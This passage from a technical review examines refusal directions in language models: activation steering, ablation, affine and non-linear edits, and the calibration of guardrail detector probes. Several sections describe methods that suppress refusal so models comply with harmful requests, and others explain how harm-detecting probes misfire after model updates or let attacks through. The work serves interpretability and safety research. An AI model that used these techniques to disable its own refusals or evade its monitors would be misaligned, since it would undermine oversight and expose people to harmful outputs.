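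A cosine of about 0.5 doesn't show that two kinds of refusal have something in common. Ten of the 11 directions were computed against the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign mean and the means for two kinds of refusal are equally far apart, the three means form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start at the benign mean are then 60° apart, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal are unrelated, so interventions are more informative than cosines.

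#### Adding each direction

Joad and colleagues tested every direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the benign ones, whichever direction they added. They conclude that all the directions act like one control, which trades refusal of harmful requests against over-refusal.

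When a model refuses nearly everything, almost any effective direction looks the same, so lower strengths are a better test. At strength 30, the crime direction made the model refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of benign requests. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed strength 60 to reach 100% and 66%, which is nearly the same trade-off. The absolute levels are harder to interpret because over-refusal was only 20% to 29% at strength 10, even though the unsteered model should have started at 50%.

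The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen. Adding it had almost no effect, leaving refusal at 50% and over-refusal at 47%.

The choice of direction had more effect on the reason the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, all 25 of its replies to harmful requests cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear. With the direction for unqualified professional advice, every refusal cited safety or ethics. Llama's reasons matched the directions less closely, and the first of these directions led most often to refusals on safety grounds.

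The reasons given for refusing might only reflect the topics of the prompts used to compute each direction. To check, the researchers rewrote the prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of replies citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects of the expected kind, and two had no effect. The directions therefore carry some information about the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests showed a large effect.

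#### Removing one direction

Removing a safety direction had less uniform effects. The table shows the percentage of 47 requests of each kind that the models still refused after the removal. Gemma refused all of these requests without the edit. Joad and colleagues gave the same requests to the other two models without checking that those models normally refused them.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
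|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Cannot be answered definitely | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| General safety concerns | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |

Most of the remaining refusal rates for non-safety requests are between about 30% and 50%, so these refusals seem to depend partly on something other than the safety direction. Safety and non-safety refusals aren't clearly separated in Llama, which also continued to refuse 43% of the requests in the general safety category.

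Directions computed from a single kind of refusal were often poor at removing refusal in general. In Gemma, none of the 11 such directions turned more than 14% of refusals into other responses. Directions computed from an even mixture of all 11 kinds turned an average of 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen, with wide variation between samples of prompts. The paper's summary gives 70% to 87% for the mixture, but its detailed results give those figures for directions computed in other ways. The evidence for a shared component is therefore weaker than the summary suggests.

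#### Shared features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the directions share. These networks approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which had 16,384 features here. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. Steering Gemma or Llama with the average of the top ten features again increased both refusal and over-refusal.

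They also compared the top 1,000 features for each kind in three layers of Gemma. They found that between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and they describe these as a shared core. They attribute differences in style and subject to more specialised features.

The overlap may make the core look larger than it is. A feature that is inactive in both groups of prompts scores zero. If fewer than 1,000 features have positive scores, these inactive features fill the remaining places and could be the same in every list. The steering results with ten features avoid this problem, but they don't show how large the core is either.

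### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Even for harmful requests, a model might represent the harm and the decision to refuse separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat-format tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

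Requests that the model handles wrongly are the best test of whether activations group by harm or by refusal. A harmful request that the model accepts should resemble other harmful requests if activations group by harm, and accepted harmless requests if they group by refusal. Zhao and colleagues found grouping by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the same pattern.

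Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The model may have misjudged how harmful those requests were, in which case both positions could represent harm. They therefore intervened on the models, using a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the request and a refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so this test alone was not enough to tell the directions apart.

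Their next test changed what a positive answer meant. After a harmless request, they asked the models whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Without steering, the models tended to answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction doesn't just produce refusals, because "Certainly" is how a model would begin to comply. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because a direction that promotes refusal words would favour "No" whether or not the model's judgement of the request had changed. A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum version of the work, asked what would happen without the fixed choice of answers. One of the researchers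 replied that the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No".

Other work supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum post, reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, before any chat training, have a modest effect on the finished chat model. A model may thus represent harm before developers train it to refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions to make refusal more robust.

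The separation also explains how a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra treat refusal as occurring when the score along one direction crosses a threshold. They found that in some languages harm was still easy to read from the activations, but harmful requests often did not move the activations far enough along the refusal direction to cross the threshold.

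### Many inputs to one decision

Different representations can have the same effect on behaviour if later layers combine them. Suppose a model computes two affine scores, h for how harmful a request is and c for how far it exceeds the model's abilities. Both are zero for the average request that the model answers, and the model refuses when h + c is greater than 0.5.

| Request | h | c | No edit | Add 1 to h or c | Set h to 0 |
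|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give career advice | 0 | 0 | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Build a botnet | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Transcribe an audio file | 0 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Adding to either score makes the model refuse everything, so an experiment that only adds directions would appear to show a single control. When h is set to zero, the model still refuses the audio request, much as Joad and colleagues found for non-safety requests. Later layers can also use h and c separately to determine the wording of the refusal.

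This model also helps explain why a direction can be good for causing refusal but poor for removing it. Adding the direction causes refusal if it has some component along the combined score and the strength is high enough. Ablating it removes only the activation's component along that direction. If the cosine between the direction and the combined score is 0.5, ablating the direction from an activation that lies along the score reduces the score by only a quarter.

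An offset could cause the same failure, because Joad and colleagues measured from the zero vector. Dang and Ngo's measurements suggest this could matter in Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest overlap at the last layer. Repeating the removal tests with the benign mean as the reference point would show how much of the failure comes from the offset.

Affine concept editing extends easily to two directions:

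v' = v − P(v) + P(m₋) + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂

Here P(v) is the projection of v onto the plane that contains r₁ and r₂. The edit replaces the activation's position in that plane with a chosen one. It now has two strengths, a₁ and a₂, and its reference point has two coordinates in the plane instead of one offset.

Such an edit could cover the different kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues found. It could also handle harmfulness and refusal if both were present in the same activation, but Zhao and colleagues found them at different tokens. An affine function of one activation doesn't describe how information moves from one token to the next, or explain why ablating one direction changes the activations along a perpendicular one in later layers. Explaining these findings requires an account of the computation between layers and tokens. That computation may be non-linear even if each layer represents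 refusal along straight lines.

### Do the pictures show a curve?

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is both multidimensional and non-linear. They ran harmful and harmless requests through six chat models with 0.3 to 3.2 billion parameters. They then compressed the activations into a few dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear, and two non-linear methods, t-SNE and UMAP.

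The non-linear methods are designed to keep points that are close together in the original space close together in the picture, and they can bend and stretch the space to do so. The table shows how well each method separated the two groups at its best layer. A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation.

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.45 | −0.62 | −0.69 |
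| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.87 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Bloom 560M | −0.41 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Bloom 3B | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.66 |

The non-linear methods separated the groups better in every model, but this doesn't show that the activations are curved, because the score also improves when each group is more tightly clustered. The score is the average distance within the groups minus the average distance between them, after rescaling, so lower is better. Suppose harmless requests are spread evenly from −1 to 0 along a straight line and harmful ones from 0 to 1. A threshold at 0 separates them perfectly, yet their score is only about −0.58. Squeezing each group into a single point improves the score to −1 without making the groups easier to tell apart.

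Non-linear projections tend to do this kind of squeezing. *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025), which applies the same three methods to heartbeats, describes t-SNE as using attractive forces to form clusters and repulsive forces to separate them. It adds that the settings of t-SNE and UMAP can change both the picture and the clusters researchers find in it. According to *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on analysing brain recordings, many non-linear projections don't preserve distances or overall shape in a directly interpretable way. It recommends using them for exploration and comparing them with linear methods.

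PCA is a weak linear baseline here because it finds the directions of greatest variation, whether or not they separate harmful from harmless requests. A linear probe on the full activations would be a better baseline. If a non-linear classifier did much better than the probe on new requests, that would be evidence that a linear readout misses some of the information that separates the two.

Hildebrandt and colleagues also point to distinct sub-clusters in the activations. These could reflect different topics or kinds of request, which would support the case for several directions. But separate clusters can lie in a flat space, so they aren't evidence of curvature. Even a curved arrangement might not affect whether the model refuses. Only an intervention can show that it does, as interventions did for the circle of weekdays.

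### What a non-linear edit can show

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trained non-linear edit that suppresses refusal in two models. Retraining the edit with the same objective but restricting it to a linear map sharply reduced its measured effect in both. Linear shifts to the same target scores at every chosen location were also much less effective than the full non-linear method.

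This comparison is better evidence of non-linearity than the pictures, because it concerns the model's behaviour. But if the restricted edit had no constant term, some of its disadvantage could come from using the zero vector as the reference point. Testing an affine version of the edit would show how much.

A non-linear edit can also outperform a linear one when the representation is flat. If the model instead refuses when either of the earlier scores, h or c, exceeds 0.5, it refuses requests at (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) but answers those at (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). No single weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce these four decisions, because any sum that puts both refused requests above the threshold and (0, 0) at or below it also puts (0.4, 0.4) above it. Two affine scores, each with its own threshold, get all four right.

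The smallest edit that prevents refusal in this model lowers any score above 0.5 to 0.5 and leaves other scores unchanged. That edit is non-linear because it treats high and low scores differently, but h and c are still coordinates in a flat plane. A non-linear edit may therefore succeed because of how the model combines several scores.

Researchers could test for curvature by taking activations for requests that a model refuses with different probabilities and moving between them in a straight line. If these activations lie on a curve, points partway along the line should fall outside the region of ordinary activations, and the model may behave erratically there. An edit that follows the curve should then control refusal more smoothly than a straight edit with the same endpoints, even if the straight edit has the right offset and enough directions.

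## Why a fixed shift works unevenly across inputs and behaviours

Activation addition shifts every activation by the same vector, but this can change the model's answer a lot on one input, barely on another and in the wrong direction on a third. This happens with many behaviours besides refusal. A better reference point helps with only one of several possible causes.

### How one push can have different effects

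Let m(v) be the model's preference for a behaviour when the activation at the steered layer is v. On a two-choice question, this can be the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour. Suppose the later layers computed the preference as an affine function, m(v) = g · v + c. Adding a r would then change it by

m(v + a r) − m(v) = a (g · r)

which doesn't depend on v, so the preference would change equally on every input.

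Even if steering shifts every input by the same amount, its effect can differ because inputs start at different levels. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of a behaviour, the probability rises from 50% to 88% for an input that starts at 0, but only from 2% to 12% for one that starts at −4. A fixed shift can therefore be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, but unequal starting levels alone can't make it move the probability in the wrong direction.

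Later layers are not affine. For a small push, the preference changes by about a g(v) · r, where g(v) is the gradient of the preference at v and points in the direction of fastest increase. That direction can vary between inputs, and the push has the opposite of the intended effect wherever r is more than 90° from it. A larger push may also move the activation to a point where the preference levels off or reverses, as power-seeking did in the experiments by Ogasawara and colleagues.

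### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse how the effect varies from one input to the next, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets, mostly two-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and potentially dangerous tendencies. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

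For each question, they tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting log-odds. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is negative when steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. In a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, most slopes clustered around a single value. In another, about preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones, the slopes formed two clusters.

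The answer labels explain part of this variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B. The models were still easier to steer towards that answer when it was labelled A in some datasets, and when it was labelled B in others. This differs from an ordinary preference for the letter B, which would change the starting level but not the slope.

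The answer labels A and B could make steering work on some questions and backfire on others. Suppose steering adds β to the log-odds of the behaviour and τ to the log-odds of choosing B over A. The total change is then β + τ when B shows the behaviour and β − τ when A does. If τ is larger than β, every question where A shows the behaviour moves the wrong way. Balanced training data would remove τ if the label effects cancelled exactly. If some τ remains, the effects may not cancel, or later layers may respond differently to the two labels. In many datasets, however, labels left most of the variation unexplained.

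How well steering works depends more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation between datasets' steerability in the two models was 0.77, despite the models' different sizes and training. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour to the prompts, datasets that had been easy to steer generally remained so, but the vectors became less effective on average, especially in Qwen.

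They argue that such prompt changes are a stricter test of the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is approximately affine over a small enough region, so success on prompts similar to those used to compute the vector might show only local linearity.

### Geometric signs of a good steering vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 on 36 of the two-choice datasets, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 to test it. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, where 50% is about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

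Two measures predicted steering success, the first of which is directional agreement. Each training question gives a difference vector, which is the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector r is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is their average cosine similarity with r.

The second measure, the discriminability index d', is the gap between the two group means along r divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. In affine scores the gap is 1, so

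d' = 1 / (standard deviation of the scores)

Scores within each group typically vary by a fifth of the gap between the groups when d' is 5, and by the whole gap when d' is 1. Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher agreement and higher d', and it had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer of their questions.

Both measures use only differences between activations, so neither depends on the position of the zero vector. A dataset can therefore score badly on both even when the reference point is exactly right.

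In a master's thesis from the same project, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, online February 2026), Braun examined whether the individual differences vary in length or in direction. Their lengths varied by similar proportions in datasets that were easy and hard to steer. But their average length was about twice the length of r in the most steerable datasets and more than four times in the least steerable ones. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which shortens r. If they all had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with r of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because the differences vary in direction.

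Agreement between the individual differences helps predict whether steering will work, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve steering. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no prompt type produced clearly better steering than the others, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. According to the thesis, instructions and examples made the individual differences agree more. A shared instruction may add the same component to every difference, whether or not that component controls the behaviour.

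Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their findings would apply to affine concept editing (ACE) or to the covariance matching of Singh and colleagues. ACE removes the spread in scores that lowers d'. But it still moves every activation along r, so, like activation addition, it should work poorly when r is a poor fit.

### The largest shift that stays in distribution

One remedy is to keep the direction fixed but adjust the strength of the shift for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (IDS; Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shifts each activation as far as it can go while still resembling activations associated with the target behaviour.

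The method first separates prompts on which the model naturally shows the behaviour from those on which it doesn't. It records the activations at the last token of each prompt and computes the difference in means, r. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce the activations to a few coordinates and calculates the mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊ of the target group. An activation with reduced coordinates x has the squared distance

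D² = (x − μ₊) · Σ₊⁻¹(x − μ₊)

from that group. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and takes correlations into account. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the target group lies, and the strength a is the largest value that keeps v + a r within the limit. Finding it requires only solving a quadratic equation.

With a single coordinate, the result is the same as ACE with a set to the upper limit. Suppose the target group's affine scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts the upper limit at about 1.39. An activation at 0 moves up by 1.39 and one at 0.5 moves up by 0.89, so both end up at 1.39.

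With more coordinates, the limit is an ellipsoid, and the final score depends on where the line through v along r leaves it. Solving for that point involves a square root, so the map is nonlinear. If the line misses the ellipsoid, IDS moves the activation to the point on the line with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. In this case the map is affine and has the same form as LEACE, but uses the target group's mean and covariance instead of the overall ones.

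Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and seven datasets, including refusal, hallucination and spam detection. On their index of steering performance, where higher is better, IDS averaged 0.38, compared with 0.20 for activation addition at strength 1.5 and 0.15 at strength 1. MERA, an earlier adaptive method that uses a linear probe's predicted error to set the steering strength, averaged 0.32. On refusal alone, IDS beat activation addition at strength 1.5 in two models, tied in two and lost in two, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored −0.19 against 0.22.

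These figures don't isolate the benefit of adaptive strength, because IDS also restricts steering to the layers where r separates the two groups well enough. The extra computation is modest, a projection and a quadratic equation per token and layer. A more serious limitation is that IDS needs prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, because without them there is no target distribution.

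### Fixing the angle and length

Pushing an activation towards one behaviour can disturb other information in it. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to limit this with a method called COAST. It fixes the activation's length and its final cosine with the steering direction, then looks for the least disruptive activation that meets both conditions.

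The activations of a given length form a sphere around the zero vector. If the steering direction points to the north pole, choosing a cosine amounts to choosing a latitude. A simpler method, Slerp, rotates the activation straight towards the pole until it reaches that latitude, so its longitude stays the same. COAST starts from the Slerp solution and moves along the latitude to reduce

(x − h) · Σ(x − h)

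where h is the original activation, x is the steered one (both scaled to length one) and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This counts changes as more costly in directions where activations are usually large. At each step, COAST removes the part of the movement that would alter the length or the cosine. If all directions are equally costly, it gives the same answer as Slerp.

Both maps are nonlinear because they depend on the activation's length and the length of its part perpendicular to the steering direction. Both also use the zero vector as their centre, so shifting every activation would change the cosines. It would also change the costs, because Nguyen and colleagues compute Σ without subtracting the mean. Measuring from zero fits how normalisation layers work, but it doesn't establish which cosine corresponds to an ordinary harmless request.

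The experiments used steering to make four chat models comply with harmful requests, and measured accuracy on six small benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of activation addition at the same rate of compliance. The models generated text 0.9% to 4% more slowly than without steering. COAST's results were much closer to Slerp's, averaged over steering angles from 0° to 180°.

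| Model | Compliance (%): Slerp | COAST | Accuracy (%): Slerp | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

Most of the improvement over activation addition therefore seems to come from fixing the angle and length, which Slerp also does, and little from the weighting by Σ.

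Nguyen and colleagues also report that, in Qwen2.5 14B, their measure of collateral damage has a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. But the data points they compare come from different steering strengths. Stronger steering moves activations further and usually lowers accuracy, so an unweighted measure of distance might correlate just as well.

### Following a curve

If activations lie on a curved surface, moving them in a straight line may take them off the surface. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead moves them along a curve fitted to the data.

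They begin by subtracting the mean activation, so the reference point is the overall mean. They then apply polynomial kernel PCA. For a polynomial of degree 2, this is like adding squares and products to the list of coordinates, so that (x, y) becomes (x, y, x², xy, y²) up to scaling, before running ordinary principal component analysis. A straight line through this longer list can correspond to a curve in the original space. Writing φ for the map into the new space, which has 20 dimensions, and z for the direction between the two group means there, the steered activation is

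v' = φ⁻¹(φ(v) + a z) + [v − φ⁻¹(φ(v))]

The term in brackets adds back what φ could not represent. The inverse φ⁻¹ is only approximate. With a polynomial of degree 1, the method reduces to adding a fixed vector. With degree 2 or 3, the map is nonlinear, so the size and direction of the shift depend on the starting activation. But the method still shifts activations by a fixed amount in the space φ maps to, rather than setting them to a given level.

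The table compares it with adding a difference-in-means vector rescaled to length one. For the first four behaviours, the figures are increases in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the other four, they are increases in a judge model's score for written answers, out of 100.

| Behaviour | Phi 3.5 mini: fixed vector | Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B: fixed vector | Curveball |
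|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball Steering did better than the fixed vector on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but on written answers each method won three or four times, with one tie. The fixed vector may have done poorly on multiple-choice questions in Phi because the strengths tried were too low, since adding a vector moved the same model's scores for written traits by 61 to 90 points.

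The method stores up to about 2,000 training activations and compares each new activation with all of them. The steering step therefore takes thousands of times as much computation as adding a vector, though probably little compared with running the model.

It is also unclear whether the gains come from curvature. Raval and colleagues argue that activation spaces are curved because the shortest path between two points, estimated with a trained neural network, is often much longer than the straight line between them. However, they measure the straight line in the network's compressed coordinates and the path in a metric derived from the original activations. If the network multiplied all distances by 5 when converting back to activations, the path would measure 5 times as long as the straight line even in a flat space.

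There is better evidence that one direction doesn't suit every input. Steering vectors computed separately for clusters of activations that lacked a behaviour differed considerably from the overall vector. This explains why an adaptive direction might help, but flat clusters could produce the same differences.

Their test on artificial data is cleaner because they controlled the curvature. The two methods performed similarly on nearly flat surfaces, but straight-line steering did much worse on strongly curved ones. No one has yet shown that real behaviours resemble the strongly curved surfaces.

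### What an offset can and can't fix

Since activation addition ignores the position of zero, a correct offset matters only to methods that set the score, such as ACE.

Suppose the offset is 1.2, and the model's preference is 4(s₀ − 0.5) on inputs that the direction fits and −4(s₀ − 0.5) on inputs where it has the opposite effect. The direction fits inputs A and B, which start at affine scores of 0.1 and 0.6. It has the opposite effect on input C, which also starts at 0.6. The table shows the preference after each edit.

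| Edit | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Add 0.5 r | 0.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Set the score to 1, measured from the correct reference point | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Set the score to 1, measured from the zero vector | −2.8 | −2.8 | 2.8 |

Setting the score from the correct reference point removes the difference between A and B, which came only from their starting levels. Setting it from the zero vector also makes them equal, but at an affine score of −0.2, where the model strongly avoids the behaviour. Input C moves the wrong way both when a fixed shift is added and when the score is set from the correct reference point. No constant can fix that without spoiling the result for A and B, so C needs a different direction.

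Curvature would limit ACE in a similar way, because ACE still moves activations along a straight line even when its offset is correct. The offset also can't control how later layers respond to the final score, which may be why large values backfired for Siu and colleagues in Gemma 2 9B.

Refusal may benefit more from a correct offset than most behaviours in these datasets, because harmful and harmless requests start at very different levels and one direction strongly affects both. For behaviours whose individual differences point in many directions, finding better directions probably matters more than finding the correct offset.

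## Detecting a behaviour: thresholds, centring and the gap between reading and control

A detector only reads activations, so a wrong offset can't push the model into an unusual state, as it can during ablation. It can still make the detector flag the wrong requests, depending on whether one ranks requests by their scores, compares each score with a fixed threshold or converts it into a cosine.

### Ranking and thresholds

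The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The affine score subtracts the same offset from every linear score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Linear and affine scores along the same direction therefore have the same AUC, and even a very high AUC is no evidence about the offset.

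Suppose three harmful requests have linear scores of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.6, and three harmless ones score 1.9, 1.3 and 1.0. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Subtracting an offset of 1.2 from all six scores does not change the AUC.

A threshold of 1.7 on the linear score flags two harmful requests and one harmless request. On the affine scale, which subtracts the offset, the equivalent threshold is 0.5. Keeping the threshold at 1.7 after subtracting the offset would flag nothing, while flagging every linear score above zero would flag all six requests. The linear and affine accounts lead to identical decisions if the threshold is chosen after the offset.

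The offset matters more when it changes after deployment. Suppose a new kind of prompt adds the same vector to every activation and raises every score by 0.9.

| Prompts and threshold | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.7 | 2.4, 2.1, 1.6 | 1.9, 1.3, 1.0 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| New, 1.7 | 3.3, 3.0, 2.5 | 2.8, 2.2, 1.9 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
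| New, measured from their own harmless mean, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.5, −0.1, −0.4 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The ranking has not changed, but the old threshold now flags everything. The mean for harmless examples has risen from 1.4 to 2.3, and measuring from the new mean restores the original decisions. This correction needs harmless examples of the new kind but no harmful ones.

The offset leaves the AUC unchanged only if all the requests share it. When the original and new prompts are scored together, some new harmless requests score higher than original harmful ones, and the AUC for all 12 falls to 0.78. A detector can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests well within each kind of prompt but less well in a mixture of them.

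### Cosine similarity

Some studies measure a behaviour by the cosine between the activation and the direction:

cos(v, r) = (r · v) / (‖r‖ ‖v‖)

Cosines depend on where the origin is, and moving the threshold can't compensate for a shift in the origin, because the shift changes the cosines of different activations by different amounts.

Let r be (1, 0), and suppose a harmful request has the activation (5, 5) and a harmless one (2.1, 1). The harmful request has the higher score along r, 5 against 2.1, as it should, but the lower cosine with r, 0.71 against 0.90. Adding (0, 10) to both activations leaves the scores unchanged, since that shift is perpendicular to r, but changes the cosines to 0.32 and 0.19, so the harmful request now has the higher cosine too.

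Centring, which here means subtracting the harmless mean first, makes the cosine independent of such shifts, but an activation very close to that mean can then get a high cosine. If the harmless mean is (2, 1), the centred activations are (3, 4) and (0.1, 0), with cosines of 0.6 and 1. The second is the harmless request, which gets the highest possible cosine because its tiny difference from the mean happens to lie along r. The centred score is safer for detection because it doesn't divide by the activation's length.

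In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in Llama 3.1 8B by the cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11. Benign prompts averaged about 0.03 and harmful ones about 0.34. Questions that averaged 0.11 to 0.12 in one format averaged 0.035 to 0.038 in another. They describe this as a roughly threefold difference, but it is about tenfold or more after subtracting the benign average.

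### When the model changes

A developer may replace a model while keeping the detector that reads it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied this situation using linear probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then ran the same prompts through an updated model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 pairs of public models and repeated the test for two of the pairs on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons.

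The share of benign prompts that were flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

If benign scores follow a normal distribution, shifting them by about 1.3 standard deviations or multiplying their spread by about 2.25 is enough to produce the worst case. Only the shift is an offset problem, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread. Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the standard deviation to explain their results. Together, the two accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases.

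The repair is simple if one has kept the benign prompts. Scoring them with the new model and choosing a new threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase. Detecting the need for a repair is harder. Across the layers tested in that phase, a rule based on changes in AUC flagged only about 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. An estimate based on the stored benign prompts' scores flagged 92% of those cases and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged.

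A probe can keep working even when the difference in means rotates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The difference in means between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weight vector, so changes perpendicular to that vector don't affect it.

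The threshold was less stable here too. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful when applied to the four base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models.

### When the prompts change

A detector's scores can shift on new prompts even if the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds on a curated set of instructions so that detectors would flag 5% of benign prompts. At that threshold, a linear probe in Llama 2 7B flagged 19.8% of benign messages from real users. A more elaborate detector, which looks at the nearest labelled examples in each layer, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% across four models, so the problem isn't confined to linear scores. Setting the threshold on real users' messages controlled false alarms better, but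 it also showed that some attacks mostly escaped detection despite a high AUC.

The shift can also go the other way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. The best threshold on the predicted probability was 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5, which is equivalent to adding 4.6 to every log-odds score. Scores for properties other than harmfulness also shift. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), scores were meant to exceed a threshold at 10% of positions, but they exceeded it at 3.8% in number-heavy answers and 12.7% in chat instructions.

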